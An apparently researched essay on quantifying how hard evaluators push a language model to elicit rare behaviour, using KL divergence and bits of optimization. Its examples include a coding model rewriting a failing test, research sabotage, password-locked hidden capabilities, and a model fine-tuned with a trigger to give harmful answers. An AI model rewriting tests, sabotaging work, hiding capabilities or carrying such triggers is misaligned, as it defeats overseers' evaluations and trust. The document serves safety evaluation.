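# Measuring elicitation pressure on language models in KL divergence and bits of optimization

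## Why evaluators want one measure of how hard a model was pushed

Elicitation is any deliberate attempt to make a language model show a target behaviour. Evaluators use it to learn what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether a coding assistant will sabotage the research it is helping with. They may sample many answers and look for the worst, train the model a little further, search for prompts that bring the behaviour out, or alter the model's internal activations while it runs. Elicitation pressure is how far a method has pushed the model's behaviour from where it started. Evaluators count effort differently for each method, and they have no agreed way to convert between the counts.

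The gap matters most in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that monitoring would catch it, or that it is unlikely to try. The last argument is the hardest to make. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats inability and control as the most concrete foundations at present, and lists arguments from observed behaviour among those that still need substantial research. When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, the argument from weakness already looked dubious, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*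 (2025). Bowman writes that the argument from the model's intentions "almost works", but he did not think his team could rule out rare failures, in which something in the context makes the model depart from its normal persona.

Evaluators look for rare failures by pushing a model toward them, so how much we can conclude from finding none depends on how hard they pushed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al.) tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed instance of research sabotage. To build on that result, a reader needs to know how far the testing moved the models from their ordinary behaviour. Safety cases about misuse already include a formal measure of effort. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al.) describes a hypothetical developer who estimates the effort needed to evade the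 safeguards and uses the estimate in a quantitative model of risk. That effort is the time or money an attacker spends. When a model misbehaves of its own accord there is no attacker, but pressure still matters because deployment will also move the model from its ordinary behaviour, through odd prompts and long contexts. A behaviour that appears after a slight push is presumably more likely to occur unprovoked than one that needs a hard push.

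Suppose four teams test one model for the same behaviour and none of them finds it. The first reports 10,000 samples, the second 50 training steps, the third 200 rewritten prompts and the fourth a steering coefficient of 4. A reviewer cannot tell from these figures which team pushed the model hardest, or whether any of them pushed it hard at all.

Computation is one candidate for a common unit. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) asked how large the difference between prompt engineering and fine-tuning is, and suggested stating how much "optimization power" it takes to elicit a behaviour. Its example was the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations a computer performs) used before the behaviour first occurs, such as 10 billion. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy, *we need a science of evals*, objected that FLOP are a unit of compute, and that optimization power (in its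 stricter sense, a measure of how improbable the result was) should perhaps be in bits, if it is quantified at all. The reply was that optimization requires computation, so 100 forward passes of an automated attack use a definite number of FLOP. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Drawing a thousand samples from a model ten times larger takes roughly ten times as many FLOP but pushes the model no harder, and a person who finds a very effective prompt in the first minute uses almost none. FLOP measure how much computation the tester used, but a reviewer of a safety case also needs to know how hard the model was pushed.

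### Policies and behaviour rates

The terms "policy" and "reference policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy is the probability distribution over outputs that a model, with its settings, gives for each input. The same weights sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, are therefore a different policy. The reference policy is the unmodified policy from which evaluators measure the push. In work on training from human feedback, such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), it is the model after supervised training on demonstrations. Evaluators can choose a different reference policy, and their choice affects every figure they calculate from it.

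The behaviour rate is the probability that a policy's output on a stated set of inputs shows the target behaviour. If a model tampers with a test in 3 of every 1,000 coding tasks of a given kind, its rate on those tasks is 0.3 per cent. Some safety arguments are about a rate like this. The core claim of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, is that a certain training method can cap the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned. Elicitation pressure is a separate quantity, since a push in the wrong direction can move a policy a long way without raising the rate.

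### Four ways of pushing

Repeated sampling can reveal rare behaviour without changing the model. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, a tester who draws 10,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. In best-of-n, the tester draws n outputs for the same input and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) treats the distribution of the winning output as a new policy, which makes best-of-n comparable with methods that change the model itself.

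Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples the tester chooses. Each step changes the weights slightly to make those examples more probable. The number of steps doesn't reliably predict the result, because the size of each step depends on the learning rate and its direction depends on the data. A model that already has the capability may need very little training. *Bits That Count* reports cases in which a single training example was enough to bring out a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures effort by the number of trained parameters, and reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance that the pretrained model was missing.

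Prompt search changes only the input. The tester, or a model the tester runs, rewrites the prompt until the behaviour appears. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to write prompts that produce a given target behaviour. The number of rewrites does not show how many strategies were tried, because two hundred rewrites could each use a different strategy or all be minor rewordings of one.

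Steering shifts a model's outputs by adding a vector, multiplied by a coefficient the tester chooses, to its internal activations. A coefficient of 4 can't be interpreted without knowing the vector, since doubling the vector and halving the coefficient gives the same intervention. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that in a simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) by exp(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here α is the coefficient, and M is larger for tokens more typical of the steered concept. When α is 4, steering multiplies the probability of a token with M = 1 by about 55 before rescaling, and that of a token with M = 0.1 by about 1.5.

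These methods are not interchangeable. *The Elicitation Game* compared them on models that its researchers had trained to hide a capability until given a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability, even in models hardened against elicitation. Steering failed to, so a team that had used only steering would have reported finding no hidden capability.

### KL divergence, worked by hand

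Whatever the method, it leaves the tester with two policies: the reference policy and the modified one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares them. For an input x, with π for the modified policy, π_ref for the reference policy and y running over all possible outputs, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

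The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the push has made each output, weighted by the output's probability under the modified policy. For a set of inputs, the KL divergence is the average of these values over the inputs.

Suppose a coding model's program has just failed a test, and the model has only three possible responses. A tester pushes the model towards the third.

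| Response | Before | After | Ratio | Log₂ of ratio | After × log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.667 | −0.585 | −0.292 |
| Asks for help | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.100 |
| Rewrites the test | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 3 | 1.200 |

The last column adds up to 0.81 bits. The unit is the bit because the logarithms have base 2, and one bit corresponds to a doubling of probability. With natural logarithms, the same sum is 0.56 nats, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers on reinforcement learning mostly use nats, often without naming the unit, and a reader who mistakes nats for bits understates the divergence by almost a third.

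KL divergence also measures how quickly a model's responses would reveal the push. At 0.81 bits, someone who knows both sets of probabilities gains, on average, 0.81 bits of evidence of the push from each response the pushed model gives. That multiplies the odds that the push took place by about 1.75. Ten independent responses give 8.1 bits on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270.

Although two of the three rows in the table are negative, the gains and losses cannot cancel to zero unless the push changed nothing. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π_ref/π and averaging over the modified policy's outputs turns the left side into minus the KL divergence, while the right side becomes at most 1 − 1, or zero. KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if every ratio is exactly 1. A KL divergence of zero shows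 that the model is unchanged only on the inputs used to measure it, and the model may still have changed on others.

The order of the two policies matters. Exchanging them in the example, so that the "before" column supplies the weights, gives 0.49 bits instead of 0.81, because the eightfold rise in rewriting the test now has a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.40. If the push makes the model rewrite the test every time, the divergence of the modified policy from the reference is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the reference policy often gives answers that the modified one never gives. Researchers sometimes compute both directions. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a trained model with its base model in one direction on text that the base model wrote and in the other on text that the trained model wrote. For elicitation, the natural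 order puts the modified policy first, since the tester collects and reads that policy's outputs.

KL divergence in this order can also be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this happens whenever a policy gives positive probability to an output to which the reference policy gives zero probability. A language model normally gives every token positive probability, so the problem arises mainly when the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens.

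A real model has too many possible outputs to list, so the tester estimates the KL divergence from samples. The tester samples outputs from the modified policy, finds the difference between each token's log-probabilities under the modified and original policies, adds up the differences along each output, and averages the totals over the samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the per-token difference as the usual working estimate.

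### Why KL is the natural candidate

The formula for KL divergence contains only output probabilities, with no term for weights, prompts, activations or the number of attempts, so it applies to any two policies however the tester made the second one. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies it to a steered model by summing the expected divergence at each token, and the same sum works for a fine-tuned model. KL divergence also doesn't depend on how much computation the tester used, so a week-long training run that leaves the output probabilities unchanged has a KL divergence of zero.

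Developers already use KL divergence to limit how far training goes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Because the trained model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the KL divergence from the starting policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the research as a question of how to use a "KL budget". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots two different methods, best-of-n and reinforcement learning, against the same KL axis. Its largest best-of-n run, with n at 60,000, reached about 10 nats, or 14 bits. The paper also concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization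 between methods, an objection that anyone proposing a common unit has to address.

Other researchers have built parts of such a unit from different quantities. *Bits That Count* measures fine-tuning by excess description length, the bits of generalizable information that a model gains from training on a dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) places in-context examples and steering vectors on one log-odds scale. It treats the examples as evidence for a concept and steering as a shift in the model's prior belief in that concept, proportional to the vector's magnitude.

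Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose the widest single scale in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure an adaptation by the length in bits of the program that carries it out, whether the program contains compressed training data, the weights of a small add-on network or a compressed prompt. On grade-school mathematics, their pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent before adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. They suggest the idea could also help judge how much easier releasing a model's weights makes an unsafe task.

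Program length and KL divergence are both measured in bits, but they are different quantities. The program is written once and used for every input, while KL divergence measures how much the answers to each input change. A prompt that takes 4,000 bits to write down might shift the answers by 2 bits or by 200. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the finished program, not the search that produced it, so a prompt counts as the same number of bits whether it was found on the first attempt or the two-hundredth. Their experiments did not cover best-of-n sampling or steering vectors.

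No published proposal seems to convert all four methods into one number. The parts exist separately, and the following sections combine them using conversions based on KL divergence. This combination has no track record in safety cases.

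## Counting how improbable the result is

Optimization power has had a definition in bits since 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed one in two blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. The definition needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline measure that gives each outcome its share of the whole space. For a finite set of outcomes the measure can be a simple count. Add up the shares of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

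$$\mathrm{OP}(y) = -\log_2 \sum_{y' \succeq y} \mu(y').$$

Here μ is the baseline measure, and y′ ⪰ y means that y′ ranks at least as high as y.

Suppose an evaluator scores a coding model's patches from 0 to 100 for how badly they weaken a test suite, and 1 in 1,024 of the model's ordinary patches scores 90 or more. A patch that scores exactly 90 then has an optimization power of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. If only 1 in 2,048 ordinary patches scored that high, the figure would be 11 bits. In Yudkowsky's example, an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target of about one in a million.

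Many evaluations record only whether a behaviour occurred. The ordering then has two ranks, with all outputs that show the behaviour tied at the top. The optimization power of each of these outputs is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline behaviour rate. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 baseline answers, that is 13.3 bits. An output without the behaviour scores zero, since every possible output is at least as good.

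### Variants of the measure

A later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reviews several ways to improve on this definition. The simplest replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. The definition then works for infinite sets of outcomes, and a score of 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. The definition also extends to actions with uncertain results by averaging the scores of their possible outcomes, so an action that yields a 10-bit outcome half the time and a zero-bit outcome otherwise scores 5 bits.

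A ranking can't express how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that with only a ranking, we also can't average the states an agent passes through over time, and can only pick out a quantile of them, such as the worst.

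One repair uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. It measures every utility from the worst outcome and calculates what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result doesn't change if all the utilities are multiplied by ten or shifted by a constant, but it depends heavily on the worst outcome. If two equally likely outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, achieving the better one scores zero bits, because all of the default expected utility comes from it. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 that never happens raises the score to almost exactly 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the measure for this sensitivity. It describes the effect as driving the score towards zero, but by its formula the score moves towards Yudkowsky's original value.

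Another proposal, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, turns the utility function into a target distribution in which each outcome has probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the cross-entropy between the actual distribution and the target, which is measured in bits. This uses all the information in the utilities. However, the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so an evaluator who switched from a 10-point scale to a 100-point scale would report ten times as many bits.

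The post does not choose between the definitions. The original is enough for a yes-or-no behaviour, since ranking only two outcomes loses no information about the distances between them. Graded scores are harder, and an evaluator who uses them has to explain how the scale affects the result.

### Objections to it

The baseline has drawn the most criticism. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?", and the answer can greatly change the number of bits. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, producing a particular 20-token sentence takes 312 bits if every 20-token string is equally likely, but only 10 bits if the baseline is the model itself and it writes that sentence once in every thousand answers to the prompt.

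One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took the objection further, arguing that a person who understood an optimizer completely would find none of its results surprising, so the measure would shrink to zero as knowledge grew. Alex Altair, who has written his own proposals on the subject, replied that the relevant surprise is that of someone who assumes no optimizer is present. Another reader was unpersuaded and called working out the default distribution "the entire problem, basically", since that distribution is what makes getting a taco easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

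This seems right for physical agents, but language models are an easier case. Their reference policy is an actual distribution, so anyone with access to it can draw samples and read the probability of each token without having to imagine a world without the optimizer. The measurement still depends on which reference policy the evaluator chose.

Choosing the preference ordering after seeing the result can also inflate the measure. Someone who flips a coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting sequence was the one they wanted can claim 30 bits of optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky addresses this by counting the bits needed to describe the preferences. Calling something an optimizer is worthwhile only if describing its goals and power shortens the total description of events. Describing an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so the coin-flipper gains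 nothing. An evaluator can avoid the problem more easily by fixing the definition of the behaviour before looking at any outputs.

The measure also ignores resources. A reader of *Optimization* objected that if we don't count evaluations, time or materials, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's post had already distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he proposed measuring as optimization power divided by the resources used. In a later discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure argued that resource limits affect the score indirectly, because a search that runs out of time achieves nothing. The critic answered that the same search would then receive different scores for ten minutes and ten years. The defender agreed and said the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available, and has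 no meaning for an algorithm alone.

Another comment there compares subtraction with the satisfiability problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One can construct examples of both in which a random guess has the same chance of success. Solving either one then earns the same number of bits, even though a program that could solve every satisfiability problem efficiently would be vastly more powerful than a calculator.

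That is a serious defect in a measure of intelligence, but evaluators can accept it because they can report separately how much effort the search took. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the same distinction between power, which we observe in the results, and effort, which depends on the search method and which people "sometimes call pressure". Despite its name, elicitation pressure is closer to power, since it leaves out the search.

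Bits also don't measure how much an outcome matters. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. One reply is that this is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions are within one per cent of the best, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that half, and another hundred bits can add very little. Deleting a log file and copying the model's weights to an outside server could be equally improbable, so a safety case needs a separate judgement of severity.

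An output can also score high by luck. About one in every 1,024 draws from an unmodified model will score at least 10 bits. The average draw also scores above zero. If outputs rarely tie, the share of outputs at least as good as a random one is roughly uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that share averages about 1.44 bits. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests correcting for this by scoring the optimized outcomes against the default distribution and then against their own distribution, and subtracting the second average from the first. The unmodified policy then scores zero.

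A related criticism of *Measuring Optimization Power* is that an improbably good result is not always evidence of an optimizer. Suppose we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without one. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, the critic wanted to divide the probability of the actual event without optimization by its probability with optimization. The inverse of this ratio appears in the formula for KL divergence, which averages over many outputs, so one lucky output does not count as pressure.

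### How much one observed bit can unlock

An optimizer that can see part of its situation does better than one that acts blindly. If a hidden coin decides which of two switches opens a door, someone who sees the coin can always open it, while someone guessing succeeds half the time. Seth Lloyd, an MIT physicist who worked with Hugo Touchette on the theory of control, told MIT News that "Control is about information". This suggests a limit, and Wentworth asked whether observing one more bit allows at most one more bit of optimization.

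An agent can gain more bits of optimization than it observes. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) describes a rule under which the world copies an agent's message into the outcome if the agent first gives the right password. The message can be any length. With a one-bit password and a million-bit message, an agent that guesses the password succeeds half the time, so it gets half a million bits through on average. An agent that sees the password gets all million through. Observing one bit therefore adds an average of half a million bits of control, and a longer message would increase the gain. However, observing the password helps only an agent that already knows the rule, and fully describing the rule may take many more bits than the password.

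In Wentworth's question, bits of optimization measure how much an onlooker could learn about the agent's goal from the outcome. KL divergence gives a different answer. *Do-Divergence* compares the outcomes of an agent that can act on its observations with those of the same agent acting blindly. It shows that the KL divergence between them can't exceed the mutual information between actions and observations, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Its example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules. Suppose the demon moves all n molecules into the right half of a container, while a blind demon would leave each one equally likely to be on either side. The KL divergence is then n bits, so the demon's actions must carry at least n bits about the molecules.

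The same limit applies to the password. An agent that knows a 50-bit password delivers its chosen message with certainty, while one that guesses at random delivers it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 50. The message's length doesn't affect this figure because the guessing agent is trying to send the same message and lacks only the password.

This limit does not carry over to elicitation unchanged, and a short prompt can exert a great deal of pressure. An evaluator who unlocks a password-protected capability in a model may shift the outputs by far more bits than the password contains. The reference policy in that case is the model without the password, which may be much less likely to show the capability than the limit's blind guesser.

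### From one outcome to a whole policy

For a yes-or-no behaviour, optimization power and KL divergence meet in a simple case. Let p be the probability that the reference policy shows the behaviour on a given input. A tester samples from that policy until the behaviour appears and keeps only the output that shows it. (Best-of-n differs in fixing the number of draws in advance.) The tester's results follow the reference policy conditioned on the behaviour: outputs without it have probability zero, and every output with it is 1/p times as probable as before. The logarithm of the ratio is the same for every output that can occur, so the average is

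$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{p} = -\log p.$$

With p at 1 in 1,024 this is 10 bits, the same as the optimization power of an output that shows the behaviour.

Conditioning on a behaviour makes it certain with the smallest possible KL divergence, because it leaves the relative probabilities of the outputs that show the behaviour unchanged. Making the model give one particular bad answer every time requires a larger divergence. If the reference policy gives some bad answer about once in a thousand samples and that particular answer once in a million, the KL divergence is 19.9 bits, of which about 10 make a bad answer certain and 9.9 select the particular one.

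Most pushes raise the behaviour rate without making it certain. Write a for the rate under the reference policy and b for the rate under the modified one. The probability of any output is the probability of its group (with the behaviour or without it) times its probability within the group. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{b\log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}}_{\text{change in the rate}} + \; b\,K_1 + (1-b)\,K_0.$$

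K₁ is the KL divergence between the two policies among outputs that show the behaviour, and K₀ is the same quantity among outputs that don't. Neither can be negative, so the total KL is at least the part that comes from the change in the rate. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that sorting outcomes into bins cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The rate part is therefore the minimum KL needed to raise the rate from a to b. A push reaches this minimum when it multiplies the probability of every output that shows the behaviour by b/a, and that of every other output by (1 − b)/(1 − a).

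Scott Garrabrant has proposed a similar general measure of optimization, which is the smallest disturbance, measured by KL divergence, that would produce a result at least as good. His version puts the default distribution first in the KL divergence, so its values differ from those here.

The coding model that rewrote its failing test illustrates this split. The push raised the rate of rewriting from 5 to 40 per cent, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.802 bits. The actual KL divergence was 0.808 bits. The difference, 0.005 bits when calculated from unrounded figures, came from a small shift between the two harmless responses, repairing the program and asking for help. The KL efficiency is the minimum divided by the actual KL divergence, here 99 per cent. Suppose the push had also made the model always answer in French, which it had previously done in one of every 64 answers, regardless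 of its other behaviour. The KL divergence would rise by 6 bits without changing the rate of rewriting, and the efficiency would fall to 12 per cent.

Take a rarer behaviour, which the reference policy shows once in 10,000 answers and the modified policy shows half the time. The minimum KL is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999} = 4.259 - 0.347 = 3.91 \text{ nats},$$

or 5.6 bits. Making the behaviour certain would take 13.3 bits, so the first half of the rise in the rate costs less than half the total. The table gives the minimum for other starting rates.

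| Reference rate | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.21 bits | 2.33 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 bits | 5.64 bits | 13.29 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.52 bits | 8.97 bits | 19.93 bits |

The derivation holds however the tester changed the policy, so the same minimum KL divergence applies to fine-tuning, a new prompt and a steering vector for a given rise in the rate. Better methods can get closer to this minimum, which is higher when the behaviour was rarer to begin with. A reviewer can use it to quickly check a reported measurement. If a team reports raising a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to one half with a KL divergence of 3 bits, either one of the rates or the KL figure is wrong, or the team measured them on different inputs.

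The floor also holds for averages over a set of inputs, but it may then be well below what any method could achieve. Suppose the reference rate is 1 in 10 on one prompt and 1 in 1,000 on another. Making the behaviour certain requires 3.32 bits on the first prompt and 9.97 on the second, an average of 6.64. The average reference rate is 5.05 per cent, which gives a floor of 4.31 bits. Calculating the minimum for each prompt and then averaging gives a tighter floor, if the tester has enough samples to estimate each prompt's rate.

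Rare behaviours make the reference rate hard to estimate. If a tester sees no cases in 10,000 independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The tester can't use zero as the reference rate, because that would make the floor infinite, but can use this upper limit instead. Reaching a rate of one half from there takes at least 4.85 bits. This figure is cautious because a lower true rate would raise the floor, though the tester would need more samples to show that.

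## Choosing the reference policy, the prompts and the length of output

The minimum KL divergence needed to raise a behaviour to a given rate depends on how often the reference policy already shows it, and so on which model the tester chooses as the reference. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The pretrained version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of them. The chat version did so for 1.5 per cent, which rose to 87.9 per cent after six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The minimum KL divergence needed to reach 87.9 per cent is 4.8 bits if the reference is the original chat model and 0.15 bits if it is the pretrained model.

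Both figures are correct. The pretrained model is a suitable reference for measuring how much safety training suppressed a behaviour, but the KL divergence from it also includes everything else that chat training changed, such as the tone of the answers. The chat model suits comparisons between methods because it is a fixed set of weights that several teams can share. A safety case, though, is about a deployed system, which usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message) and its own sampling settings. If the deployed system is the reference, removing the system prompt counts as part of the elicitation pressure. That seems right, since users normally use the model with the prompt in place. But every revision of the system prompt then creates a new reference policy.

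For a safety case, the deployed system is probably the best main reference. A tester can add the others cheaply by scoring the same outputs under each of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{chat}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The last term averages over the modified policy's outputs, so it is not the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained models. It is negative when the modified policy mostly gives answers that safety training had made less probable. Adding the published KL divergence of the modified policy from the chat model to that of the chat model from the pretrained model therefore doesn't give the modified policy's divergence from the pretrained model.

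### The prompts

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) write in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that researchers usually report the average KL divergence over a corpus of prompts. This average depends heavily on the corpus. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safer, found a high divergence between a trained model and its base model on safety prompts, but a very low one on general prompts.

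An average over prompts from real use describes what users encounter, but the target behaviour may be irrelevant to nearly all of those prompts. Prompts that encourage the behaviour are more sensitive, but their average does not apply to ordinary use. There is no agreed way to combine the two averages. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026), a theoretical analysis of safety training, lists the lack of a rule for combining prompts among its limitations. Reporting a separate figure for each set of prompts avoids the problem.

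An average can also hide a trigger, an unusual input that switches a behaviour on. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a KL divergence of 30 nats from the reference policy on 1 prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. The average is 0.003 nats, which most readers would take for no change. Yet 30 nats is enough to make the model always give an answer that the reference policy would give about once in ten trillion attempts. An estimate from a random sample of 1,000 prompts is also likely to be wrong. The sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing no trigger, which makes the estimate zero, and if it contains one, the estimate is 0.03 nats, ten times the true average.

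Qi and colleagues built a model of this kind. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 100 more that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. Without the trigger, the rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.0002 bits. With the trigger, it reached 82.3 per cent, which requires at least 4.1 bits. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found no meaningful rise.

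Percentiles and the largest per-prompt value show uneven pressure across prompts better than the average does, but only if the sample contains at least one affected prompt.

### Direction and temperature

Papers on training call the KL divergence with the modified policy first the "reverse" KL, and often describe it as mode-seeking. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses it for this property, to drive a model towards a single, explicit kind of refusal. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh explain that minimizing this divergence encourages the fitted distribution to concentrate. Because the description is about the effect of minimizing the divergence in training, it is irrelevant to a tester who only measures it.

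Some researchers avoid choosing a direction. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two directions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the midpoint between them and can't exceed 1 bit, even when one policy excludes outputs that the other allows. For the coding model that rewrote its failing test, the average of the two directions is 0.65 bits and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.14 bits, compared with the 0.81 bits calculated earlier.

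The cap stops a few extreme tokens from dominating an average, but it makes the Jensen–Shannon divergence a poor measure of elicitation pressure. Making a behaviour certain gives a value close to 1 bit whether its original probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion. The average of the KL divergences in the two directions is even worse here because it is infinite.

Temperature matters because it rescales the log-odds between tokens. Suppose a model must start its answer with one of two tokens, a refusal or an agreement, and at temperature 1 it agrees once in 1,000 times. Making agreement certain then takes 10 bits. At temperature 0.5 the log-odds double, the model agrees about once in a million times, and making agreement certain takes 19.9 bits. At temperature 2 it takes 5 bits. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, the KL divergence is either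 zero or infinite.

The reference policy should keep the deployed system's temperature even if the tester raises the temperature during the test, because raising it itself adds elicitation pressure. Qi and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 54.9 per cent of their requests from Llama-2-7B-Chat by varying the temperature and related settings. If the deployed system excludes unlikely tokens, the tester may have to calculate the KL divergence from the probabilities before that exclusion to keep it finite, and should report doing so.

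### Tokens, answers and agent runs

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The KL divergence of a whole answer is therefore the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

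This is the chain rule, where y_{<t} is the text before token t. That text must be sampled from the modified policy, and the marker that ends the answer counts as a token. Stopping the sum after a fixed number of tokens gives a lower bound on the total, since no term is negative.

A divergence of 0.02 nats per token is very hard to detect in any one token, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. That is enough to take a behavior that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 answers and make it appear in every answer.

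The per-token average doesn't show how a push is distributed across tokens. In a 500-token answer, a push that adds 10 nats at one token and nothing elsewhere has the same average as one that adds 0.02 nats at every token. The average also depends on length. A push that totals 8 nats but shortens the answer to 100 tokens has an average of 0.08 nats, four times as high, although its total is lower.

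These effects become extreme in agent runs, in which a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. A long run might contain 50,000 tokens of the model's own text. Tool results add nothing to the KL divergence, because the same command in the same situation has the same distribution of results under both policies. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 1,000 nats. Suppose the push also raised the rate of sabotage from 1 in 10,000 runs to one half. The minimum KL for that rise is 3.9 nats, so the KL efficiency is 0.4 per cent, and nearly all of the divergence came from changes in wording and other changes unrelated to sabotage. A small average can mislead in the opposite direction, because at 0.0001 nats per token the same run still totals 5 nats, which is more than the minimum for that rise in sabotage.

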